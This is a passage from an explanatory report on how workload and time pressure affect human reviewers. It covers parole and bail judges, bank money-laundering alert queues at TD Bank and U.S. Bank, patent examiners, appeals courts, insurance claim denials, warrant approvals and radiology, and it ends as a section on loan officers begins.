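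The researchers also tried to separate the effect of the number of decisions from that of time spent in session. Each alone predicted fewer favourable rulings, but only the number of decisions remained significant when they analysed both together. This would distinguish decision fatigue from Mackworth's vigilance decrement. However, the number of decisions and time in session were so closely correlated (0.72) that the researchers could not cleanly separate their effects.

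The argument depends on later cases being like earlier ones. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, interviewed lawyers, a parole judge and others involved in the hearings and concluded that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session. They made up about a third of the cases and won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Success rates would therefore fall towards the end of a session even if the judges never tired.

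This objection explains only part of the pattern. If every represented prisoner went first and every unrepresented one last, the success rate would fall from 35% to 15%, whereas the observed rate fell from 65% to nearly zero. The original researchers replied that the decline remained after they controlled for representation. But Glöckner (2016) pointed out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not report whether it remained as large.

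### How a tireless judge could produce the same curve

Glöckner showed that a judge who never tires could produce much of the decline just by avoiding long cases before a break. He simulated a judge who makes no errors, hears cases in random order and grants 36% of requests, the overall rate in the parole data. The judge has a rough time limit for each session. If the next case looks likely to run past it, the judge takes the break and hears that case first afterwards.

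In Glöckner's simulation, when five minutes remain before a break, 46% of the unfavourable cases would fit but only 12% of the favourable ones, because favourable rulings take longer. Only about 13% of the cases short enough to start would therefore end in the prisoner's favour. The longer cases move to the start of the next session and raise the success rate there. As a result, the simulated rate of favourable rulings falls steeply before each break and jumps after it, even though every decision is correct.

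This explanation requires the judge to have some idea of how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues said that judges knew nothing about the coming case. Glöckner replied that judges might be able to estimate its length from the thickness of the file or from who is representing the prisoner. He also simulated a judge with no foresight, and the decline disappeared. It came back when he made each ruling slightly dependent on the one before and left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done for their graph.

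The size of the reported effect was another reason for doubt. A fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to a standardised difference of 1.96, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect in psychology. Glöckner contrasted this with an experiment on mental depletion that 23 laboratories ran with 2,142 participants. That experiment found a difference of 0.04, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Real hearings may be more draining than laboratory tasks, but that would have to explain a very large difference between the two results.

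In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), including two of the original researchers, analysed 804 new rulings from the same setting. The share of prisoners granted parole fell from about 60% to about 30% over a session. With controls for the prisoner, the judge and other factors, each additional place in the order lowered the chance of parole by about 1.4 percentage points. The fall is smaller than in the original study, perhaps partly because the new study kept the last 5% of cases in each session. Danziger and colleagues had left these cases out, which Glöckner criticised.

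Meier and colleagues confirmed that prisoners heard later were less likely to have a lawyer, but 11 of the 12 characteristics they checked had no clear relation to case order. They also analysed represented and unrepresented prisoners separately and concluded that lawyers did not explain the decline. If judges were putting off long cases until after a break, hearings at the start of a session should last longer, but they did not clearly do so. Dropping the first three or last three cases of each session made the estimated effect smaller but did not remove it.

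Accounts of what determined the order of cases still conflict. Danziger and colleagues said it depended, with rare exceptions, on when the prisoner's lawyer arrived. Meier and colleagues cite officials who said the Israel Prison Service set it at random. The new paper is also a discussion paper by a team with a stake in the original finding. It still makes a real decline in these hearings more likely than Glöckner's simulation alone would suggest, though a much smaller one than the famous graph shows. It doesn't establish the cause, and the team lists hunger and changes in mood as alternatives to mental fatigue.

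### Bail decisions from morning to midnight

*Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue* (Shroff and Vamvourellis, 2022), a much larger study of judges, found a much smaller effect. It examined 96,318 arraignments by 41 judges in a large American city between 2010 and 2015. At an arraignment, a judge decides whether to release a defendant without conditions until the next court date or impose a restriction, usually money bail. Judges sat from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. or from 5 p.m. to 1 a.m., with a meal break in each shift. They heard cases roughly in the order in which the police had made the arrests, so the ordering problems of the parole study are less likely here.

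Raw release rates fell by almost 20 percentage points between 9 and 11 a.m., which looked like fatigue, but most of that fall disappeared once Shroff and Vamvourellis adjusted for the defendants' records, the charges and other differences between cases. After the adjustment, rates still fell between 10 a.m. and 1 p.m. and between 6 p.m. and 9:15 p.m., by about 6 points each time. They did not fall during the sessions after lunch or after dinner.

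Meal breaks did not restore release rates either. The rate was 0.5 percentage points higher in the half-hour after lunch than in the half-hour before, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 3, which rules out a rebound nearly as large as the one in the parole study. The dinner result is less reliable because judges sometimes worked through that break.

Shroff and Vamvourellis then asked whether judges increasingly deferred to prosecutors. If agreeing with the prosecutor is the easy option, agreement should rise as judges tire and drop after a meal. Neither pattern was clear in the 39,157 cases with a recorded request. The measure is rough, because prosecutors may tire too and it counts money bail of any amount as agreement. A stricter measure that accounted for the amount gave almost identical results.

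A smaller study suggests that fatigue may affect parts of a hearing that court records leave out. *Tired Judges?* (Torres and Williams, 2022) used observations of 284 bail hearings in two New Jersey jurisdictions. One judge engaged less with defendants as the session went on, and both judges' bail amounts were related to case order or session length. As in the larger study, the paper found no evidence that fatigue affected how often judges departed from prosecutors' recommendations. Because the study covered only two judges, the results could reflect personal habits, but they raise the possibility that a judge listens less while still making the same broad choice between release and bail.

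### Why steady decisions can still be careless

Of the four effects, the rare-target effect is the best supported among trained professionals, because Evans and colleagues tested it with the same cancers in real screening work. The vigilance decrement is well established in the laboratory, but the mammography trial could not show whether it affects screening readers. Habituation is clear among ordinary computer users but is less consistent among clinicians.

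Decision fatigue probably exists in some professions, but its size varies greatly and its mechanism is unclear. Shroff and Vamvourellis themselves think it is real, because careful studies have found it elsewhere. They cite evidence that clinicians order fewer cancer screenings and prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics as the day goes on. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* also found time-of-day effects among loan officers, and an electronic system assigned their cases, which removes the objection about case order. But the arraignment data don't fit well with the theory that decisions use up a mental resource that food and rest restore.

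A time-of-day study compares people with themselves a few hours earlier, so finding no change does not show that their review was careful to begin with. The random reviewer described earlier would show no decision fatigue, because it would stop 3% of harmful requests at nine in the morning and 3% at five in the afternoon.

Arraignment judges may show a milder form of this. Shroff and Vamvourellis had no data on the length of individual hearings, but those they watched were generally brief. They note that judges may rely on rules of thumb. A judge who sets bail whenever a defendant has missed an earlier court date can apply that rule all day without tiring, but it leaves out most of what is in the file.

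The judges in the same data also disagreed with one another. For cases with identical recorded characteristics, the standard deviation of release rates between judges was almost 10 percentage points. A judge one standard deviation above the average and a judge one below it would differ by nearly 20 points, more than three times the fall before lunch. A defendant's chances of release depended much more on which judge heard the case than on whether it was heard just before lunch. The release rates can't show which judges were right, because the court learns whether defendants would return only if it releases them.

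## When alerts outnumber staff: money-laundering queues in banks

A bank that screens transactions for money laundering can largely control how many alerts its staff review, unlike doctors and judges, who have little say over how many cases reach them. The bank writes the rules that produce the alerts and hires the people who read them. When alerts outnumber staff, it can hire more people or change the rules to produce fewer alerts. Changing the rules is much harder to see from outside, because the missing alerts never reach a reviewer who could override or ignore them.

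### From a monitoring rule to a suspicious activity report

US banks must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that it involves criminal money or has no apparent lawful purpose. They send these suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that enforces the rules. Law enforcement agencies use the reports to find and investigate suspects.

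Many reports of suspicious activity begin with a rule in the bank's monitoring software. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) against TD Bank describes one that issued an alert when a personal account received at least two transfers totalling $10,000 or more within five business days. A first-line analyst checks for an innocent explanation, such as the sale of a car. If the analyst finds none, the case goes to an investigator, who examines the customer's accounts more closely and decides whether the bank should file a report. Branch employees can also refer customers directly to the investigators. The bank generally has 30 days to file after it first detects the suspicious facts.

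By this time the money has usually moved. If no one reads the alert, the transfer stands by default and the customer keeps the account, much as an ignored drug warning lets the prescription go ahead.

### Backlogs and faster reviews at TD Bank

A bank with too many alerts can let them pile up, spend less time on each, produce fewer, or hire more staff. TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, has tried all four. FinCEN found that more than 70,000 alerts were waiting in 2018 and that staff handled fewer than 60% within the bank's own time limits. When a senior executive called the situation "really concerning" in 2019, the global head of anti-money-laundering responded partly with a plan to "scale back review or investigative rigor." The bank also brought in contractors, whose work its own employees described as "sub-par, shoddy, and incompetent." It cleared the backlog in 2020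 after adding full-time staff and overtime.

TD Bank admitted the facts in its plea agreements with the Justice Department but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's account. These details are therefore FinCEN's findings, though for many of them FinCEN quotes the bank's own records.

Working through the backlog created a second one, in account closures. Investigators found more customers whom the bank wanted to drop, and requests to close accounts rose by 62.5% in early 2019. Until about that summer, one employee reviewed all the requests for retail accounts. Extra analysts at the first stage do little good if the reviewer at the next stage has no more time. From 2018 to 2021, customers awaiting closure received more than $5 billion. One of them, a brokerage firm with over $200 million in suspicious foreign activity, kept its accounts for about nine months after investigators had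 asked to close them.

### U.S. Bank: cutting alerts to fit the staff

The most detailed record of a bank choosing to produce fewer alerts is about U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest in the country. It comes from FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) and a statement of facts attached to the *Form 8-K* (2018) of the bank's parent company, U.S. Bancorp, which accepted the prosecutors' account as true.

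From 2004, U.S. Bank used monitoring software with two tools. One scored each transaction by how unusual it was for the customer. On the vendor's advice, the bank set a fixed number of alerts per month for this tool instead of reviewing everything above a given score. It cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew. The other tool used 22 rules to search for specific patterns. In internal memos, the bank justified the lower quota for the scoring tool by noting that the rules were better at finding suspicious activity. That would have been a sensible use of scarce time if the bank had not also capped the six rules that produced the most alerts.

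Another setting blocked most new alerts on an account that had triggered one in the past 90 days, no matter how suspicious the new activity looked. A 2013 review of only three rules concluded that this setting had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts. In June 2013, a report on wire transfers flagged more than 57,000 customers, possibly with some duplicates, and staff investigated fewer than 100.

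For much of this time the bank had 25 to 30 investigators. It also had good evidence that the caps were excluding suspicious activity, because from at least 2007 its staff regularly investigated a small sample of alerts from just below the cut-off. In the year to November 2011, between 30% and 80% of these led to a suspicious activity report, depending on the rule. FinCEN puts the average at 50%. In the emergency department described earlier, only 7% of the alerts staff were expected to read were appropriate. The two standards differ, but U.S. Bank was clearly discarding many alerts that were worth investigating.

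In December 2009, the bank's anti-money-laundering officer told the chief compliance officer that 17 of 47 sampled alerts had led to reports (36%, although his memo gave 26%) and that staff were "stretched dangerously thin." He asked for a meeting about hiring and got no answer, so he wrote again in April 2010. Several months later the bank hired two investigators.

In April 2012 the bank ended the tests. According to the minutes, it did so because most of the suspicious customers would eventually cross the threshold and be reviewed anyway. The employee who came up with this explanation admitted that it relied on a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers had done so. U.S. Bancorp later conceded that it ended the tests mainly because they kept finding suspicious activity that it lacked the staff to handle.

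A new anti-money-laundering officer ordered an end to the monthly quota soon after he arrived in 2012. The bank replaced it with a fixed score chosen to keep producing about 500 alerts a month, though such a score looks like a judgment about risk. The caps on the rules stayed until 2014, when an examiner from the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, began asking about them. Until then, officials had avoided disclosing that staffing determined the limits.

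The bank then reviewed several six-month periods of old transactions, which produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late reports, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. Of those reports, 1,528 concerned activity the bank had missed because it suppressed alerts. Most of the others involved money transfers by non-customers at its branches, which the software had never monitored.

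About 9% of the new alerts led to a report, far below the 30% to 80% in the earlier tests. The figures are compatible because the tests sampled the strongest of the discarded alerts under four rules, while the later exercise covered far more transactions. As a bank lowers its threshold, each additional alert should be less likely to lead to a report, and at some point the bank has to stop. U.S. Bank's mistake was to choose that point based on headcount, and to keep doing so when half of the next alerts in line deserved a report.

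U.S. Bancorp paid $613 million in penalties, partly for a separate failure involving Scott Tucker, a lender later convicted of racketeering and money laundering. In 2011 an investigator at the bank told supervisors that Tucker was hiding behind shell companies. Although the review had identified the problem, the bank closed only some of his accounts and filed no report until it received a subpoena in 2013. FinCEN also fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000. By 2018 the bank employed 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts, compared with 32 investigators in 2012.

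### Transactions that no rule examined

TD Bank went further and left whole categories of payment out of its monitoring. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*, 92% of transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024. The bank did not monitor most cheques or any domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that carries wages and bill payments.

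This was partly because the bank froze its rules during two long software projects, but managers also rejected changes because of the work they would create. When staff proposed updating the list of high-risk countries, senior managers approved only changes that would leave the number of alerts the same or reduce false ones. Staff could therefore take countries off the list but not add any. Adding every high-risk country to the rules on cash machine withdrawals would have raised monthly alerts by more than 250%. The bank also dropped a plan to apply some of its terrorist-financing rules to Zelle, a service for payments between individuals, because they would have produced too many alerts. It introduced a rule designed for Zelle in February 2023, almost six years after the service launched.

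FinCEN found that in early tests of its rules, the bank concentrated on reducing false alerts and paid little attention to missed crimes. Judging a monitoring system by its precision is dangerous because a bank can raise precision by deleting its noisiest rules. Analysts will then see fewer false alerts, but the detection rate will fall. Even testing the analysts with planted cases wouldn't reveal this drop if the cases were added to the queue after the software had filtered it.

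TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering and agreed to pay about $3.09 billion in total. It was the first US bank to plead guilty to that charge, according to the law-firm blog Financial Services Perspectives (2024). FinCEN estimated that the bank had failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions.

### How fear of fines can make reports useless

Penalties like these give banks a reason to report more. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models mathematically how excessive reporting makes reports less valuable. In the model, this happens even if the police remain perfectly attentive, unlike in the cry-wolf effect described earlier.

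A bank examines a transaction and gets either a high or a low signal of money laundering, which is correct with probability δ. Let α be the share of all transactions that is laundering. The probability of laundering after a high signal, β₁, is simply the signal's precision. With α at 1% and δ at 90%, it is 8.3%, as for the detector in the first section. After a low signal, the probability is

β₀ = α(1 − δ) / (α(1 − δ) + (1 − α)δ)

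which comes to 0.11% with the same figures. If the bank reports only high signals, a reported transaction is about 74 times as likely to be laundering as an unreported one, which tells the police where to look.

The bank cannot pass on everything it knows about a customer, so the police learn only whether it filed a report. The government fines the bank if it successfully prosecutes laundering that the bank failed to report, but there is no fine for reporting an innocent customer. In a simplified version of the model, the bank files whenever the expected fine exceeds the cost of a report:

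β × d × F > c

Here β is the probability of laundering given the signal, d is the chance that the government proves unreported laundering, F is the fine and c is the cost of filing. Suppose that d is 5% and a report costs $100. It is then worthwhile for the bank to report transactions with a high signal if the fine is above $24,000, and those with a low signal too if it is above about $1.8 million. Above that second threshold the bank reports everything, so a report implies a 1% chance of laundering, which is what the police would have assumed without it.

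Regulators call this defensive filing. Takáts proposed lowering fines, while keeping them high enough that banks still examine transactions, and charging a fee for each report so that banks bear some of the cost of useless ones. His model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government would then investigate more, which already raises a bank's risk of being caught.

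In support of the model, Takáts noted that US fines and reports had both risen over the previous decade while money-laundering prosecutions had fallen. This is weak evidence, because many other things changed in those years, including prosecutors' priorities after the September 2001 attacks. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) made a better test in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, comparing Italian banks that supervisors inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they did not, before and after the inspections. Inspected banks then filed more reports, especially if supervisors took action afterwards, and the increase included both high-quality and poor reports.

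This counts against the idea that any added pressure dilutes reports. But it doesn't refute the model, which predicts dilution only when penalties are excessive, because some of the Italian supervisors' actions were only letters of reprimand. Gara and colleagues worked for the Bank of Italy and its financial intelligence unit, the two bodies whose inspections they were evaluating. U.S. Bank failed in the opposite way, by reporting too little, and it saved on salaries for years before it was fined.

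### How many alerts lead anywhere

Consultants and software vendors often claim that 90% to 95% of money-laundering alerts are false, frequently without giving data that readers can check. The claim is roughly right if "false" means that an alert did not lead to a report, as was the case for 91% of the alerts in U.S. Bank's review of old transactions. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed some 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. The ratio is approximate because one report can cover several alerts and some reports begin with staff referrals rather than alerts.

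The claim has much less support as an estimate of how many alerts are harmless. Analysts may close an alert about a real launderer, and they may report an innocent customer, as a bank once did with the former presidential candidate Bob Dole. Like an override rate, the figure measures only what analysts decided, so it would reach 100% if exhausted analysts closed every alert without reading it.

How much police appear to use the reports depends on the measure. Europol, the European Union's police agency, found in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that authorities investigated only about 10% of suspicious transaction reports further. But the US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2020 that 72% of the relevant staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used banks' reports, including routine reports of large cash transactions, between 2015 and 2018. Investigators can search for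 a suspect's name years after a bank filed a report, so one that prompted no action on arrival may still prove useful. FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023, so most could go unread even if most investigators found some useful.

None of these figures measures whether analysts make more mistakes as their workload grows. U.S. Bank's tests sampled alerts that nobody had read, and the evidence on TD Bank's backlog covers delays and complaints about quality but not error rates. Compliance Services Group, a consultancy, describes another bank penalised by FinCEN, where analysts reviewed an average of 100 alerts a day. If that was the average for each analyst, they had less than five minutes per alert, which is only indirect evidence of error.

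Banks can also mishandle referrals that lead to a filed report. In May 2020, employees at a TD Bank branch reported two people who were working together to deposit cash at several branches and machines. Both belonged to a network that moved more than $400 million through the bank. Investigators filed a suspicious activity report, but it did not explain the collusion clearly or name both people as subjects. The bank's statistics would still count this as a productive referral. FinCEN blamed poor training, so the error may have had nothing to do with volume.

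In October 2025, FinCEN and the federal banking regulators reduced some of the work that banks had been doing as a precaution. They clarified that a bank need not file a suspicious activity report merely because a cash transaction is close to $10,000, the level above which banks must report cash automatically. Banks also need not conduct a separate review after each report to see whether the suspicious activity has continued, or document a decision not to file. Deciding not to file is the most common outcome of an alert, so dropping the documentation saves time, but it also makes it harder for an auditor to tell whether an alert was dismissed carefully.

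## What reviewers do when they have less time per case

The banks' records don't show whether analysts make worse decisions when they have more alerts to read. Testing this requires a change in workload unrelated to the cases themselves, and three studies each use one. US patent examiners get less time per application with each promotion, two US appeals courts suddenly received thousands of immigration cases, and two Israeli court districts gained extra staff because of where their buildings were.

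### Patent examiners who lose hours with each promotion

US law presumes that a patent application meets the requirements. An examiner who can't state a reason to reject it has to grant the patent, and a grant needs almost no written justification. Obviousness is the slowest reason to establish, because the examiner usually has to piece together several earlier publications and explain why a skilled person would have combined them, while a single publication that covers the invention is enough to show that it isn't new.

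The patent office sets the hours for each application according to the technology and the examiner's pay grade, and each promotion cuts them by 10% to 15%. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at grade 7 to 23.4 hours at grade 14. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) uses these cuts to measure the effect of review time. It compares each of some 9,000 examiners with the same person at other grades, using about 1.16 million applications. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners should not have been getting better inventions.

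An examiner's grant rate rose by 18.6 percentage points between grades 7 and 14, or by 10.3 points after controlling for years of experience. The average grant rate was 68%. Promoted examiners also based a smaller share of their rejections on obviousness. They contributed a smaller share of the earlier publications cited in the patents they granted, a crude sign that they were searching less.

Examiners who stayed at one grade for several years eventually became less likely to grant a patent, perhaps because they got better at finding grounds for rejection. The next promotion raised their grant rate again.

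To check whether the extra patents were weaker, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices have similar standards but spend more on each application. Patents granted at grade 14 were 7 percentage points less likely to succeed at both offices than patents granted at grade 7. The average was 44%, so this is a drop of about 16%. If the number of grants rises by 15% at the same time, the number that succeeds abroad hardly changes (1.15 × 0.84 ≈ 0.97), which would mean that almost none of the extra patents passed there. This rough calculation assumes that grants rose as much for inventions with foreign applications as for the rest, and a refusal abroad doesn't prove that a US patent is invalid.

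The main objection is that promotion changes more than how much time examiners have. At the top two steps, they also gain the authority to sign off on some or all of their own work, and they may become careless once nobody checks it. But grant rates also rose at earlier promotions that brought no such authority. Frakes and Wasserman add that obviousness rejections fell the most, which is consistent with a shortage of time, but a lazy examiner would also drop the hardest work first. Grant rates later fell while examiners stayed in the same grade, which is more persuasive. Supervision could explain this only if supervisors relaxed at each promotion and then gradually tightened up again.

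Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the patent office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time per application as a grade 7 examiner. They based this on the larger of their two main estimates, so the true number could be much lower.

### Appeals courts flooded with immigration cases

In 2002 the US Attorney General set out to clear a backlog of some 56,000 deportation cases inside the Justice Department. The faster rulings led to a surge in appeals to the federal courts, mostly to the Second Circuit, which covers New York, and the Ninth Circuit, which covers the West Coast. Caseloads rose by more than 40% in those two circuits but changed little in the others.

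In *Lightened Scrutiny*, Huang (2011) examined how a surge in immigration appeals affected other cases in the same courts. He studied civil appeals, such as contract, copyright and civil rights disputes, from late 1997 to late 2005. Judges in the two circuits with the surge began to overturn trial courts less often, while the reversal rate in the nine comparison circuits stayed roughly flat. The outcome of a copyright appeal in New York, for example, therefore seems to have depended partly on the number of immigration appeals before the same court.

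An earlier staffing crisis in the Second Circuit provides another test of this result. By early 1998, five of the court's 13 judgeships were vacant, and reversals had fallen sharply. Reversals rebounded after the Senate filled four of the seats later that year. Politics probably does not explain the pattern, because the share of judges chosen by Democratic presidents rose both when reversals fell and when they recovered.

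The evidence suggests that the civil appeals themselves had not become weaker. Huang found no sudden change in the number filed, and the pattern held when he looked only at private disputes in which every party had a lawyer. The immigration appeals also bypassed the trial courts, so they could not have affected civil cases at that stage.

The study is strong evidence that workload changed who won, but it can't show whether the decisions got worse, because it can't show which of the lost appeals deserved to succeed. An appeals court's main advantage over a trial judge is that it has more time to think. A court that loses this advantage may be right to defer more to the trial judge, and forcing it to reverse as often as before could introduce mistakes. The study also can't show how the change came about, since the data don't identify judges and much of a court's work passes through law clerks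 and staff lawyers.

### Israeli judges with a lighter caseload

The third study examined the effect of giving reviewers more time. In 2012 the Israeli courts appointed six senior registrars to hold evening hearings in two of the country's six magistrates' court districts. Administrators chose the two districts for the location of their buildings, not for their performance. The appointments cut each judge's civil caseload there by an estimated 14%.

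In *Manna from Heaven for Judges*, Engel and Weinshall (2020) compared 2,085 randomly sampled small claims from all six districts before and after the change. Small claims suit this comparison because the courts assign them at random and most of the parties are private individuals without lawyers, who are unlikely to move a case to a less busy court.

With lighter caseloads, judges were more likely to hear witnesses and decide a case on its merits, and they wrote fuller opinions. As a result, plaintiffs were at least 18% more likely to win everything they had asked for and recovered at least 13% more of the sum claimed.

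Only two districts received registrars, so some other local change in 2012 could look like an effect of caseload. But the districts had not differed systematically before the appointments, and little changed afterwards in the four that received none. As with the appeals courts, the study shows that outcomes changed, but not that they became more accurate, though fuller hearings make this plausible.

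In an older paper, *The productivity of judges in the courts of Israel*, Beenstock and Haitovsky (2004) found that appointing more judges did not increase the number of cases the courts completed, because each judge then completed fewer. They took this as evidence against setting the number of judges by caseload. Their result is compatible with Engel and Weinshall's finding that judges put much of their spare time into the cases, because a count of completed cases doesn't show whether judges used that time for leisure or for listening to witnesses.

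### Why less time favours the default outcome

In all three studies, time pressure shifted outcomes in one direction, probably because one outcome requires the reviewer to find something and the other is the default. If time pressure only made reviewers more error-prone, they would make more mistakes in both directions.

Suppose 40 of 100 patent applications contain a fatal flaw, and each ten hours of searching uncovers half of the flaws that remain. With 20 hours per application, an examiner finds 30 flaws and grants 70 patents. With ten hours, the examiner finds 20 and grants 80. The examiner has become no less honest or skilled, but there are ten more errors and all of them are wrongful grants. In general, if b is the share of flawed applications, t the time spent on each and h the time needed to find half the flaws,

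grant rate = 1 − b(1 − 2^(−t/h))

As the time examiners have for each application approaches zero, the grant rate approaches 100% regardless of the applications' quality, which amounts to rubber-stamp approval.

An appeals court leaves the trial court's ruling in place by default. Huang cites an appeals judge, Ruggero Aldisert, who warned that some rulings survive because reversing them would require a time-consuming, researched opinion. Another appeals judge, Patricia Wald, wrote that time pressure contributes to the many appeals that fail because a lawyer did not raise a point properly earlier. This shortcut usually hurts the appealing side. In a small claim, the plaintiff has to prove the case, so a judge with no time for witnesses is more likely to leave a good claim unproven.

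The same pressure can therefore make one institution lenient and another harsh. Engel and Weinshall cite research by Best and Tiede (2015), which found that US federal judges were less likely to sentence below the guidelines when their caseloads were heavy. Following the guidelines is the easy option for these judges, and it led to longer prison terms. This evidence is weaker than that from the three main studies, because busy courts may also get different defendants.

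### Cigna's denials in 1.2 seconds

Health insurers can make denial the default. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, had a system that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* said it took ten seconds to deny 50 claims.

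Few patients challenge such decisions, so a wrong denial usually costs the insurer nothing. According to the public broadcaster OPB, US insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2% of them.

Cigna disputed this account, saying it had built the system to speed up approval of certain routine claims. Managed Healthcare Executive, a trade magazine, reports that the company denied using an algorithm to reject claims without review. Two members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued Cigna in federal court in California. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports that they argued Cigna broke state rules by failing to review claims thoroughly, fairly and objectively.

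Whether 1.2 seconds could be enough depends on the question the doctor had to answer. If the policy doesn't cover a test for a given diagnosis code, a glance at the test and diagnosis codes may be enough, but then the software has already made the decision and the doctor's approval adds almost no protection. If the answer depends on the patient's condition, even an expert can't judge the case without opening the file.

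Cigna's doctors also faced time targets for cases that did require reading. In a later ProPublica investigation, Debbie Day, a former medical director at the company, described dashboards from early 2022 that allowed four minutes for a request to approve expensive treatment in advance and four and a half minutes for a hospital discharge decision. Day said colleagues complained that they could not do the work properly in that time. She also said that speed affected raises and bonuses, while Cigna said it did not use the dashboard scores to track individual doctors.

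### Search warrants in Utah

Police in Utah apply for search warrants through an electronic system that records when a judge opens and decides each request. The Associated Press reported in *Data: Most Utah warrants approved in less than 3 minutes* that, of the nearly 9,400 warrants judges approved in the year from April 2017, more than half received less than three minutes of review. In one case described by The Salt Lake Tribune (2018), a judge viewed a five-page statement for 34 seconds before letting police put a tracking device on a suspect's car. If each page held 300 words, the judge would have had to read more than 2,600 words a minute to finish it, about ten times the normal rate.

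*Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), a later and much larger study, examined more than 33,000 warrant applications over three years. Judges eventually approved 98% of them, and over 93% on first submission. Such high approval rates could mean that judges were not reading the applications or that police were submitting good ones.

Court officials had offered innocent explanations for short reviews when the earlier figures came out. A judge who has already rejected an application needs little time to check the correction, and an officer who wants several warrants in one investigation may repeat the same facts in each. The first explanation can't account for many of the short reviews, because judges approve so few applications on a second attempt. The second could account for more. The Salt Lake Tribune also quotes the state court administrator, who pointed out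 that defence lawyers can challenge a warrant later but conceded that they rarely do.

Members of the Utah judiciary still reject the study's conclusions, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). Review times alone can't resolve the dispute, because not every application needs a full reading.

### Telling expertise from inattention

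Radiologists have argued about fast review for years and have tested it in experiments. Radiology has a default too, since a radiologist who sees no abnormality reports none. Sokolovskaya, Shinde, Ruchman and colleagues (2015) asked five radiologists to report on 12 imaging studies at their normal speed and on another 12, of similar complexity, twice as fast. Major misses rose from 6 in 60 reports to 16 in 60. Applied Radiology's *The tradeoff dilemma* notes that five of the major misses at the faster speed were in the simplest cases, so haste affected more than subtle findings.

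Five people are too few for a reliable estimate, although four of them did worse at the faster speed. Doubling the pace overnight is also a harsher test than most workplaces would impose. In ordinary practice, the link between speed and errors is less clear. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) describes a two-year study at a London teaching hospital in which speed seemed to contribute less to errors than other human and technical factors. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports that some radiologists expect faster readers to be more accurate, arguing that specialists are both quicker and better at the kinds of scan they know well.

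These findings are compatible because a specialist may be faster and more accurate than a generalist, yet still miss more when rushed than when given enough time. At the patent office, examiners became more likely to find grounds for rejection after years at one grade, but less likely when a promotion reduced their time per application. A fast reviewer's good record is therefore weak support for giving everyone less time.

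Average times can also mislead if they use the wrong unit. AuntMinnie's *Is it medical negligence to interpret an image quickly?* reports an estimate that on-call radiologists have 0.86 seconds for each image in scans such as CT. This isn't directly comparable to Cigna's 1.2 seconds, because one CT scan can contain hundreds of images, many nearly identical to their neighbours. The article concludes that reading an image in under a second is the current standard of care, which is a defence against a charge of negligence but doesn't show that the standard is safe.

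More detailed records can help distinguish expertise from inattention. An expert should slow down for long or unusual cases, while someone who is just clicking will spend about the same time on everything. The Utah records allow this test because they contain review times and, for approved warrants, the full text of the police statements. Logs can also show what a reviewer opened. The ACR Bulletin, a magazine for radiologists, cites a $2 million settlement in a case where a radiologist's keystrokes pointed to lax reading.

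A reviewer may open every page without taking any of it in. To check more directly, a second expert who doesn't know the first decision can judge a random sample of the fastest cases and a sample of slower ones of similar difficulty. If the fast decisions contain no more errors than the slower ones, the reviewers probably knew what they could skip.

The best evidence would come from giving reviewers extra time on randomly chosen cases. If their decisions stay the same, they already had enough time. The Israeli appointments came close to such an experiment, and a 14% cut in caseload changed who won. Patent examiners also seem to need more time, although they have between 10 and 45 hours for each application. The length of a review therefore doesn't show by itself whether the review is too short, because that depends on how much more the reviewer would find by continuing to look.

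## Credit decisions: tired loan officers and unread files

Lenders eventually learn whether a borrower repaid, so they have a better chance of finding out which of their decisions were wrong than patent offices and appeals courts, which rarely do. Credit is therefore a good place to test whether reviewers under pressure make worse decisions or only different ones.

### Where a person can change the result

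A loan application usually gets a score early on, a model's estimate of how likely the applicant is to repay. The bank calculates the score itself or buys it from a credit agency. Software may then decide the clearest cases. For the others, staff prepare a file and a loan officer decides. A large or difficult loan may need a second signature from someone more senior.

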